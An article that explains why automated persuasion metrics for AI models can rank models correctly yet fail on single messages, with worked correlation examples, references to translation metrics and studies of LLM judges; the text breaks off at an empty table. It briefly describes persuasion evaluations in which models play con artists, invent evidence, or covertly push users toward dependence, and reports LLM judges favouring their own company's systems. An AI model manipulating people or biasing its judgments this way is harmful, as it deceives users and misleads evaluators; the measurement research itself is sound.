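# Ranking AI models versus predicting individual messages with automated persuasion metrics

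## What automated persuasion metrics measure and the three predictions asked of them

An automated persuasion metric is a score that software computes for how persuasive a text or conversation is, without measuring any change in people. Researchers use these scores mainly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The score stands in for an experiment in which people read a message or talk with a chatbot and then report what they believe.

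Demand for these scores has grown as models have become more capable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots shifted people's political opinions more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models have agreed to assess.

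An automated persuasion metric may rank a set of models correctly and still fail to predict which of a model's messages will persuade, or whom. So the statement that a metric "agrees with human data" means little unless the reader knows whether it predicted a model's average persuasiveness, the success of a single message, or a particular person's reaction.

### The experiment that a metric replaces

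Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is to people with a randomized experiment, as in a drug trial. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant first rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a fixed position, and the others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

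The persuasion effect is a difference between two averages:

persuasion effect = (average rating afterwards in the persuaded group) − (average rating afterwards in the control group)

If the persuaded group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap between them comes from the conversation rather than from differences between the people in each group. Subtracting the control group's result also removes changes that would have happened anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The subtraction uses only the final ratings, but the statistical analysis also adjusts for the initial ones. Because people start from very different views, this adjustment makes the estimate of the effect more precise.

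Studies differ in their control groups and in how they measure the outcome. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that the groups differed only in the persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed most of their control group an unrelated video, and collapsed a five-point scale into "supports the policy" or "does not". Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used a 0–100 slider because a coarse scale misses small shifts and leaves people already near an end no room to move. The outcome can also be behaviour. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control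 group.

### Why developers want something cheaper

Experiments of this kind take a lot of time. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the 2025 study collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations averaging nine minutes each, or over 13,000 hours of participants' time. New models come out faster than that. Chen and colleagues tested four leading models in August 2025, but newer ones were released within months, so they ran a second experiment in November to include them. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month, too late to be tested.

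Large samples do not guarantee a clear answer either. Chen and colleagues had 12,988 participants in their August experiment. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 22.4 percentage points, and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8. These were the largest and smallest effects among the four models on that issue, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Separating models with closer effects would require even more participants.

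Some persuasion tasks would also be unethical to test on unsuspecting people. Among the nine automated methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, one has the model play a con artist and another has it invent evidence for a false claim. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of 30 automated methods, gives the same reasons for automation: human studies are costly and slow, and ethics limits what they can cover. Ethics doesn't rule out every study of harmful persuasion. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people take everyday advice from a chatbot that in some conditions had a hidden and harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it. But the chat was short and participants were fully debriefed afterwards, so the study was very different from actually defrauding someone.

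An automated comparison avoids most of these limits. Dementaviciute and colleagues planned about 2,500 persuasion attempts for each of fifteen models, roughly 37,000 in total, without recruiting any participants.

### Four kinds of metric

The most direct approach is to ask a language model which text is more persuasive. In one such LLM-judge test, which Dementaviciute and colleagues call *Rationale*, the model under evaluation receives a debate topic and two arguments on the same side, and writes a case for recommending one of them. The judge, GPT-4o, then decides whether that case or a reference text by GPT-4 is more persuasive. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judge models can favour a text because of where it appears. The result is a win rate between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the model writes as persuasively as the reference. The score reflects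 the judge's opinion of the texts, and the procedure involves no change in belief, real or simulated.

A trained scorer replaces the general-purpose judge with a model that has learned from human comparisons. In *Rewrite Text*, the scorer receives a passage by a human author and the evaluated model's attempt to make it more persuasive. The scorer is a small language model trained on people's verdicts about which of two texts is more persuasive. It returns a single number, which is positive if the rewrite is better and negative if the original is. Those verdicts record how persuasive people judged the texts to be, which may differ from how much the texts changed their beliefs. A scorer can also be trained on belief outcomes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025 with 56,283 conversations for which they knew the participant's resulting belief.

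In tests with a simulated persuadee, a second language model plays the person being persuaded. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) built such a framework in *Persuade Me if You Can* to replace slow and expensive human annotation. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the two models exchange seven messages about a claim that might come up in a political debate. The simulated persuadee rates its support from 1 to 5 before and after, and the score is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A move from 2 to 4 is two steps out of a possible three, or 0.67. Some tests record an action instead of a rating. In *MakeMePay*, the simulated person holds an imaginary $100, and the score is the number of dollars that a model playing a con artist persuades it to hand over.

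The last type of metric counts a feature of the text, such as the number of fact-checkable claims in a transcript, and needs no notion of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other instructions. GPT-4o also did the counting, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. This correlation shows that GPT-4o counts such claims well, but only data from people can show whether making more claims is associated with more persuasion.

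### Which model, which message, which person

Users want three kinds of prediction from these scores. The first, at the **model level**, is which of several models has the largest average persuasion effect across many messages and people. Examples include Chen and colleagues' comparison of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and a developer's test of whether a new release persuades better than the last one.

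The **message level** concerns single messages or conversations. For example, a campaign might need to choose which of ten leaflet drafts to print. Hackenburg and colleagues automated a similar choice in their 2025 experiments. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and a trained scorer picked the one with the highest predicted effect. A score that only separates good models from bad ones would not help here, because all the candidates come from the same model.

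**Person-level** prediction estimates how far a given individual's opinion will move, which varies a great deal between people. In the 2025 data, the average condition shifted opinions by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict each participant's change of belief from the conversation, with or without information about the participant.

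Persuasion in humans is harder to measure for a single message than for a model, and hardest for a single conversation. A model's average effect can be estimated from thousands of people. A written message can be shown to several hundred readers and compared with a control group to estimate its average effect. A conversation happens once, with one person, and cannot be repeated on others, so the only human outcome available is the change between that person's two ratings. Nobody can observe the persuasion effect on an individual, because the same person cannot both have and not have the conversation. Researchers instead try to predict the change in the person's rating, which includes any drift that would have occurred anyway.

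### Average first or correlate first

Researchers usually report how well a metric agrees with human data as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that equals 1 when two sets of figures rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The same data can produce several correlations, depending on when researchers average it. Machine translation researchers have long had standard terms for these correlations. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes the two versions used below, but for translation systems instead of the models compared in persuasion research.

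Let *x*<sub>ij</sub> be the metric's score for message *j* of model *i*, and *y*<sub>ij</sub> the persuasion effect of that message in people. There are *N* models. A bar marks a model's average over its messages. The model-level correlation averages first and correlates afterwards, across models:

$$r_{\text{model}} = \operatorname{corr}_{i}\left(\bar{x}_i,\ \bar{y}_i\right)$$

The within-model correlation goes the other way round. It correlates scores and effects among the messages of one model, repeats this for every model, and averages the results, a formula that *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) also gives:

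$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{corr}_{j}\left(x_{ij},\ y_{ij}\right)$$

A metric's accuracy at ranking models can differ widely from its accuracy at predicting the effects of individual messages. In an invented example, two models have each written three messages. The metric is a simulated persuadee that predicts how many points each message will shift opinion, and an experiment has measured the actual shifts.

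| Model | Message | Metric score (predicted shift) | Persuasion effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| **A** | **average** | **5** | **5** |
| B | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| **B** | **average** | **8** | **10** |

For the model-level correlation only the two rows of averages count. Model B has the higher score and the higher effect, so *r*<sub>model</sub> = 1. (With two models the value can only be 1 or −1, as a straight line runs through any two points. A serious test needs many more. Even with the fifteen models of Dementaviciute and colleagues, a rank correlation near zero carries a standard error of about 0.27.)

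The within-model correlation is the average of the correlations calculated separately for each model. Model A's scores differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and its effects differ from their average by 1, −1 and 0. The products of these pairs add up to −1, and the squared differences add up to 2 for both scores and effects, so the correlation is −1/√(2 × 2) = −0.5. The same steps give +0.5 for model B, so *r*<sub>within</sub> = 0. The metric ranks the better model higher, but on average its scores don't predict which of a model's messages is better.

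The correlation across all six messages, ignoring which model wrote each one, is 0.83. This high figure comes entirely from the gap between the two models, so it isn't evidence that the metric can judge individual messages. A correlation over messages is evidence about the message level only if it was computed within each model, or if all the messages came from one model.

Although that example is artificial, real metrics have long shown the same pattern. BLEU, a score that rates a machine translation by its overlap with a human one, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems translating into English, but below 0.5 for single sentences, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). One reason for the difference is that errors on single items can cancel out in an average. The way scores are grouped also affects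 which metric ranks highest. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* found that any two ways of calculating the correlation ranked the metrics differently, and that the rankings diverged more when the grouping changed.

### Getting the order right and getting the size right

These correlations don't depend on whether the predicted effects are the right size. In the table, the metric predicts that model B will move people by 8 points, but they moved by 10. It also predicts a gap of 3 points between the models, when the true gap is 5. Doubling every score in the metric's column would leave both correlations unchanged, but the metric would then predict 10 points for model A when the true effect is 5. Agreement in size is called calibration, and it must be checked separately. Shen and colleagues found that language models' predictions correlated at roughly 0.3 to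 0.5 with people's changes of belief, but that some models systematically overstated the size of the changes and others understated it.

Most metrics don't measure the size of an effect directly. To convert a win rate of 0.7 or a count of 25 claims into points on a belief scale, researchers have to fit a line from score to effect using models for which human results exist. In the table, each extra point of score on that line corresponds to 1.67 points of effect, so a new model with a score of 11 should move people by 15 points. That prediction may be right, but it assumes that the line continues beyond the models used to fit it, which is a strong assumption for a model stronger than any tested so far.

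Users need a calibrated metric if they have set a limit, such as that no model may shift opinions by more than 12 points, but not if they only have to choose between two models. A metric can also be well calibrated on average without ranking models correctly. For example, a metric that predicted 7.5 points for every message in the table would match the overall average perfectly but could not tell model A from model B.

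## Why a metric can rank models correctly and fail on single messages

How far one person's opinion moves after one conversation depends on the model, on what it wrote in that conversation, and on the person. Averaging over many conversations removes most of the variation that comes from messages and people but keeps the differences between models. The same metric can therefore rank models very well and be almost useless for predicting the outcome of single conversations. If a metric makes the same error on every message from one model, averaging does not remove that error, so the metric can rank models badly even when it predicts single conversations well.

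### The parts of a single outcome

Let *y*<sub>ijk</sub> be the change in the rating of person *k* after message *j* of model *i*, minus the average change in the control group. It splits into four terms:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + m_i + t_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the average persuasion effect across all the models, *m*<sub>i</sub> is how far model *i*'s average lies above or below μ, and *t*<sub>ij</sub> is how far message *j* lies above or below its model's average. Everything else goes into *e*<sub>ijk</sub>: how receptive the person is, any drift that would have happened anyway, and inconsistency in using a 100-point slider. Showing a written message to many people separates *t* from *e*, but in a live conversation only their sum can be observed.

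As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between models, 3 points between the messages of one model, and 20 points between people reading the same message. If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add up to 4 + 9 + 400 = 413, so the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 20.3 points. Models then account for about 1% of the variance in single outcomes, messages for about 2%, and people for about 97%.

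### What averaging does to the correlation

Take a metric that gives every message the true average effect of the model that wrote it. This metric ranks models perfectly and contains no information about individual messages. Its covariance with a single outcome is the variance between models, 4, since the message and person parts are unrelated to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

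$$r = \frac{4}{2 \times 20.3} \approx 0.10$$

A researcher who checked the metric against single conversations would find almost no relation and might well discard it. If the researcher instead averages 1,000 conversations for each model, each with a new message and a new person, the message and person variance shrinks from 409 to 0.409. The model averages then have a variance of 4.409 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the same metric's correlation with them is 4/(2 × 2.1) = 0.95.

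What has changed is the reliability of the human data, meaning the share of the variance in the model averages that is real difference between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/n}$$

In the example the variance between models is 4 and the variance within them is 409. Reliability is 0.01 for one conversation per model, 0.49 for a hundred and 0.91 for a thousand. Its square root is the correlation that a metric reaches if its scores match the models' true averages exactly: 0.10, 0.70 and 0.95. A less accurate metric gets proportionally less. If its scores correlate at 0.8 with the true averages, researchers with 1,000 conversations per model should expect to see about 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. (These are the values for a very large collection of models. A study with nine or fifteen will scatter around them.)

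The formula assumes that every conversation uses a new message. If a study shows 1,000 people a single text from each model, the message variance of 9 doesn't shrink, and even the metric that matches the true averages reaches only 0.55.

Averaging over many messages cancels random errors in the metric, just as it cancels noise in the human data. A hypothetical LLM judge might score each message as the true average of the model that wrote it, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its scores for single messages would correlate at only 0.11 with the messages' true effects. Averaged over 1,000 messages, its error would shrink to about a third of a point, and its model averages would correlate at 0.94 with those measured in people. A developer could get a good ranking of models from this judge, but nobody should use it to choose individual messages.

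A perfect message scorer, which gives each message its true average effect, would still have a correlation of only 0.18 with the outcomes of single conversations, because differences between people account for nearly all the variation and the score includes no information about them. Within one model, the correlation is 0.15. If researchers instead show each message to 400 people and average the results, the variance due to people falls from 400 to 1, and the within-model correlation rises to 3/√10 = 0.95.

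The next table adds a metric that gives only the difference between a message's effect and its model's average effect. It ranks the messages within each model perfectly but contains no information about which model is better.

| What the metric's score equals | Single conversations, all models together | Messages shown to 400 people, all models together | Messages shown to 400 people, within one model | Model averages over 1,000 conversations |
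|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true average of the model | 0.10 | 0.53 | none | 0.95 |
| The true effect of the message | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The message's effect relative to its model's average | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Like the pooled correlation for models A and B, the first two columns of numbers mix messages from different models, so they are a bad guide to what a metric can do. All three metrics score between 0.10 and 0.18 on single conversations, though they differ completely in what they can predict. The metric in the last row reaches 0.80 across messages but is useless for ranking models.

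### When the better judge of messages picks the wrong model

The metric in the last row fails because it contains no information about models, but a metric can also fail because its information about them is wrong. For example, a scorer could rate each message at its true effect but add 5 points to every message by model C, because model C is wordy and the scorer rewards length.

| Model | Message | True effect in people | Metric score |
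|---|---|---|---|
| C (wordy) | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| **C** | **average** | **8** | **13** |
| D (brief) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| **D** | **average** | **10** | **10** |

The scorer ranks messages perfectly within each model (a within-model correlation of 1) but ranks the models in the wrong order (a model-level correlation of −1). Any bonus above 2 points, the true gap between the models, is enough to reverse their order. A campaign that uses model C can rely completely on this metric to pick its best draft, but a developer who uses it to find the more persuasive model will get the wrong answer. Scoring another thousand messages would only make that answer look more certain.

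The two examples differ in how the metric's errors are distributed across messages. Errors that vary from one message to the next make predictions about single messages unreliable, but they mostly cancel out in a model's average. An error shared by all of a model's messages doesn't affect comparisons among those messages, but it shifts the model's average by its full amount. Users can't tell from a metric's overall error rate which of these errors it makes.

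Answer length may not bias current LLM judges much. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, though they tried only one set of judging instructions. The same experiments show a clearer example of consistent error. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, but answers in one of the two positions won about 62% of the time, when an unbiased judge would give each position 50%. Repeating a judgment can therefore show that a verdict is stable, but it can't rule out this kind of bias.

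Complete reversals occur in practice. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search rankers, which sort documents by relevance to a query. Some used language models, and others were artificial "oracle" rankers with controlled amounts of error. Human assessors placed a selected group of the oracle rankers above every language-model ranker, but LLM judges put all the language-model rankers on top.

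When outcomes have only two levels, a judge that treats every model alike ranks the models correctly. Suppose each message either works or fails, and the judge passes 70% of those that work and 30% of those that fail, whichever model wrote them. If a share *p* of a model's messages work, its average score is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so better models score higher. But *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis, found that with three or more levels, treating every model alike no longer guarantees that the scores determine the ranking.

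A judge can order kinds of message correctly and still rank models wrongly. Suppose that messages move people by 0, 1 or 2 points, and that the judge gives these average scores of 0, 0.2 and 2, regardless of which model wrote them. Every message by model E moves people by 1 point, so its true average is 1 and its score is 0.2. Model F moves people by 2 points with 30% of its messages and by nothing with the rest, so its true average and its score are both 0.6. The judge ranks F first, although E is more persuasive. This happens because the judge is poorly calibrated. It compresses the step from 0 to 1 point, which lowers the score of a model that is consistently but moderately persuasive.

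### Ecological correlations

Sociologists have found the same problem in data on regions and their residents. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), William S. Robinson compared illiteracy with foreign birth in the 1930 United States census. States with a larger share of immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, but immigrants themselves were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was comparatively literate.

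Robinson called a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation and warned against substituting it for a correlation between individuals. The model-level correlation is an ecological correlation, with models in place of states and messages in place of residents.

The correlations at the two levels combine into the one that researchers get by pooling all messages:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_x B_y}\; r_{\text{model}} + \sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

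*B*<sub>x</sub> is the share of the variance in metric scores that lies between models, and *B*<sub>y</sub> is the same share for the effects in people. The formula calculates *r*<sub>within</sub> from how far each message's score and effect are from its own model's averages. Because the spread is equal in every model here, this gives the same result as averaging the models' separate correlations. For models C and D, the shares are 77% and 60%, and the pooled correlation is 0.68 × (−1) + 0.30 × 1 = −0.38. This single figure does not show that the scorer orders the messages within each model perfectly but orders the models in reverse.

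The formula allows a high value of either *r*<sub>model</sub> or *r*<sub>within</sub> alongside a high, zero or negative value of the other, so neither can be inferred from the other. Evidence on how often they differ in practice comes mostly from research on translation, summarisation and chatbots' answers, in which people rate or compare the quality of texts but researchers don't measure changes in belief.

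### BLEU and the value of steady errors

The best-known example is BLEU, which is more reliable for ranking whole translation systems than for scoring single sentences. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* examined where the sentence scores go wrong. In one test item, the human translation had two words, a surname and a verb. One system left the surname in Chinese characters, and BLEU gave its output a high score of 0.71, although people rated it among the worst. Another system translated a sentence about closing two factories correctly but worded it differently from the human translation. People rated it above average, but BLEU gave it 0.07.

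The same analysis suggests why average BLEU scores ranked systems well. Among translations from Chinese, sentences with a very high BLEU score were almost always good, because they nearly matched the human version, but bad and average translations received similar scores. A better system produces more near-matches, which raises its average, even if BLEU carries little information about the other sentences.

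BLEU also makes errors that averaging doesn't remove. It correlates poorly with human ratings of rule-based translation systems, and its correlations rose when researchers left those systems out. A system-level correlation of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of system were included.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much of a metric's error comes from this kind of bias. They studied 261 translation systems, forming 1,324 pairs, and repeatedly resampled the test sentences and human ratings to see how often each metric ranked the wrong system higher. BLEU disagreed with the human verdict on 14.1% of pairs. Bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points of that, which would remain even with unlimited test sentences and noise-free ratings. The choice of test sentences contributed less than one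 point. On 17 summarisation systems, ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, was wrong on 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias.

Wei and Jia treat human ratings, by contrast, as unbiased but noisy, so a metric can compare systems more accurately than a small number of ratings can. The metric BERTScore, which compares texts using numerical representations of their meaning, picked the better translation system about as accurately as 600 human ratings per system.

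They also calculated how many ratings a "perfect annotator" would need. This rater always gives a sentence its true score, like the perfect message scorer above, but for translation. The perfect annotator would need 300 ratings to match BERTScore, so removing all the noise in people's ratings only halves the number needed. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the sentences, since every system translates some better than others. To detect a difference of one point on a 100-point scale, even this annotator would need to rate at least 10,000 sentences. The five best Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were within three points of each other.

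These comparisons depend on the human ratings being unbiased. Most of the raters were crowdworkers and researchers, and other studies found that professional linguists score translations differently. If the linguists are right, part of the bias that Wei and Jia attribute to the metrics comes from the raters.

### Close rivals and small fields

The reliability formula depends on how much the models differ. If the standard deviation between models in the example drops from 2 points to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the correlation between the human results and a metric that matches the true averages falls from 0.95 to 0.62. Any bias in the metric also matters more, because a smaller error can reverse the ranking of two models.

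*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that the metric ROUGE agreed much less with human judgments when the systems being compared had similar scores. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE had a tau of 0.45 with human judgments in one dataset and 0.73 in another. The paper then kept only pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by at most half a point, because recent papers typically claimed improvements of that size over earlier systems. On those pairs, tau was 0.08 in the first dataset and 0.0, the level expected from chance, in the second.

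On this account, much of ROUGE's reputation came from pairs 5 or 10 points apart, which almost any metric would order correctly. BERTScore had a similar but milder problem, with its tau falling from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

Only a few pairs are that close, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that human judgments may be too noisy to show which system in such a pair is better. With 100 summaries per system, human rankings from two random draws of documents agreed at a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. That figure covers all pairs, including easy ones, so agreement must be lower among close pairs. A tau near zero therefore reflects both failures of the metric and noise in the human ranking, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

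LLM judges have a related weakness. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that judges that compare every system with the same reference model ranked systems well only within particular ranges of capability, even where the usual test gave a high overall correlation. An evaluator comparing this year's leading models therefore learns little from a correlation computed over models ranging from very weak to very strong.

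A different problem arises when a study compares only a few systems, because correlations at the system level can fail to reach significance even when those at the sentence level do. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared three automatic metrics with human ratings of meaning, grammar and fluency for nine systems, each on 223 inputs. The data came from WebNLG, a competition for programs that turn database entries into sentences. At the sentence level, all nine combinations of metric and rating correlated significantly, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.73. At the system level, the only significant correlation was between METEOR, a metric based on matching words, and the rating of meaning.

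These results don't show that the metrics rank systems badly, even though they look like the reverse of BLEU's pattern, with success on sentences and failure on systems. With nine systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and more if researchers correct for testing several combinations. The sentence-level analysis had far more data points, so it could detect much weaker relations. Some of the sentence-level correlation may also reflect differences between good and bad systems, and Shimorina doesn't give separate results for each system.

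Papers also differ in what they mean by a "validated" metric. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists the level at which well-known metrics were first validated. BLEU and ROUGE were first validated on systems, and BERTScore on both systems and single texts. Among LLM judges, Prometheus was first validated on single texts and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval on systems. All of these metrics came with good correlations, but the one for Prometheus supports using it to score single texts, while the one for AlpacaEval supports using it to rank systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a critique of LLM judging in search research, recommends reporting agreement on individual labels alongside any correlation between rankings, so that a good ranking doesn't hide inconsistent judgments.

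### LLM judges as rankers of models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well LLM judges rank models. The study used ten language models, each asked for a verdict in four ways, and eight reward models, which are scorers trained to tell better answers from worse ones. Each of the resulting 48 judges scored the answers of 63 systems to the same 500 instructions. The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

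The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, which means it put about 92% of pairs in the same order as people did. The tenth-best model reached 0.78. The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. For most models, asking for a score worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed rival.

Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, and found that judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. They acknowledge that the mismatch could have other causes, since their prompts differed slightly from RewardBench's and developers may have tuned some reward models to do well on that benchmark.

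Part of the explanation is that some judges exaggerated people's preferences. Where people preferred one system's answers about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer them more than 90% of the time. This makes the judge a badly calibrated predictor of how people vote, but it helps with ranking because a larger difference between systems is easier to detect from few answers. More decisive judges did rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55).

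Favouritism had the opposite effect. The more a judge's errors varied from system to system, the worse it ranked the systems, with a correlation of −0.56. Most judges overrated the model Athene-70B, often ranking it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. These are shared errors like those in the example with models C and D, but in real data and across many judges. However, the human votes concerned different questions from those the judges saw. Gera and colleagues had to assume that the two sets were similar enough, and some of the apparent favouritism could come from differences between them.

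Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided the problem by giving judges the same comparisons people had voted on. Five LLM judges from three companies re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. One of the study's preregistered hypotheses was the common belief that LLM judges often disagree with people about single answers but still rank systems much as people do.

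For single battles, Han and Kim used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is usually much lower than percentage agreement. Norman and colleagues report that on one popular benchmark, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.48. The last column of the table follows from tau.

| Judge | Single battles (kappa) | Ranking of nine systems (tau) | Pairs ordered differently from people, out of 36 |
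|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The hypothesis required a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.217, but the median tau was 0.667, so the hypothesis did not hold in general. It does fit Flash-Lite and Haiku, which agreed with people weakly on single battles and almost perfectly on the ranking. With 25 verdicts, these two judges identified the system people preferred in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. In eight of those pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. The judges' verdicts varied less than individual human votes, much as Wei and Jia found for translation metrics.

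Luna had a different problem. In 16 of the 23 pairs, it did not settle on the system people preferred at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts. It scored Anthropic's systems about 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a loss counts 0 and a win counts 1. Opus and Sonnet also favoured their own company's systems, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. Tau alone would not have revealed any of this, because with nine systems, random errors could also have produced each judge's ranking. The bias became visible only when the researchers sorted the battles by company.

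The low kappas call for some caution because each battle has only one user's vote. If that user has unusual taste, a good judge will disagree with the vote, just as even a perfect message scorer correlates weakly with results from single conversations. A higher kappa also doesn't mean a judge is better in absolute terms. Han and Kim point out that the cheaper judges were closer to the preferences of Arena voters, who may reward presentation over correctness. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor results, and the researchers dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

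An evaluator without human data can sometimes catch a biased judge by asking a second one. In Han and Kim's study, this worked when one judge was bad. Luna alone was right in 7 of the 14 pairs where it reached a clear verdict, and in 7 of the 8 where Haiku agreed with it, but requiring agreement left 15 of the 23 pairs without a verdict. The check didn't help with two good judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, because each got one pair wrong and it was the same pair. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) gives a possible reason, which is that LLM judges can agree because they respond to the same surface features of a text rather than to its quality. Only comparison with human data will reveal a bias that all the judges share.

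## How well automated metrics rank models by persuasiveness

To check whether a metric ranks models correctly, researchers need a ranking based on data from people. Three large studies of political persuasion provide such rankings. They separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but the leading models are often so close that even thousands of participants aren't enough to determine their order.

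### How far apart models are in experiments on people

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared the widest range of models. Its 24 models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. Twenty-two of them had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time. Researchers then asked 25,982 Americans for their opinions, most of them after reading one message. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and each doubling in size added about 0.9 points.

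Models near the top of the ranking were hard to tell apart. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is probably at least forty times smaller. The standard deviation between models was only 1.0 point after accounting for size (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8), while the standard deviation between messages was 3.4 points. Each model wrote 30 messages, so variation between messages gives a model's average a standard error of about 0.6 points (3.4/√30). That is more than half the size of the differences a metric would have to detect among models of equal size. Each of the 14 smallest models also had only about 350 readers, compared with roughly 2,400 for each of the four largest.

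Live conversations produced clearer gaps between models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. The gap between the first two has a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of about 0.43 points. If the other gaps have similar standard errors, five of the six pairs differ significantly, and the exception is Grok 3 and the August 2024 GPT-4o, which are 0.5 points apart.

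The 2026 comparison of seven frontier models by Chen and colleagues consists of two experiments with four models each, and only Grok 4 was tested in both. The effects in the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the chatbots always argued for the same side of an issue in August but always argued against the participant's initial view in November. The order was still similar, with Claude usually first, Grok last, and GPT and Gemini in between.

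The next table averages the August effects over the two issues. The first column of numbers gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side, and the second gives the shift on the original five-point scale.

| Model | Increase in share on the chatbot's side | Shift on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
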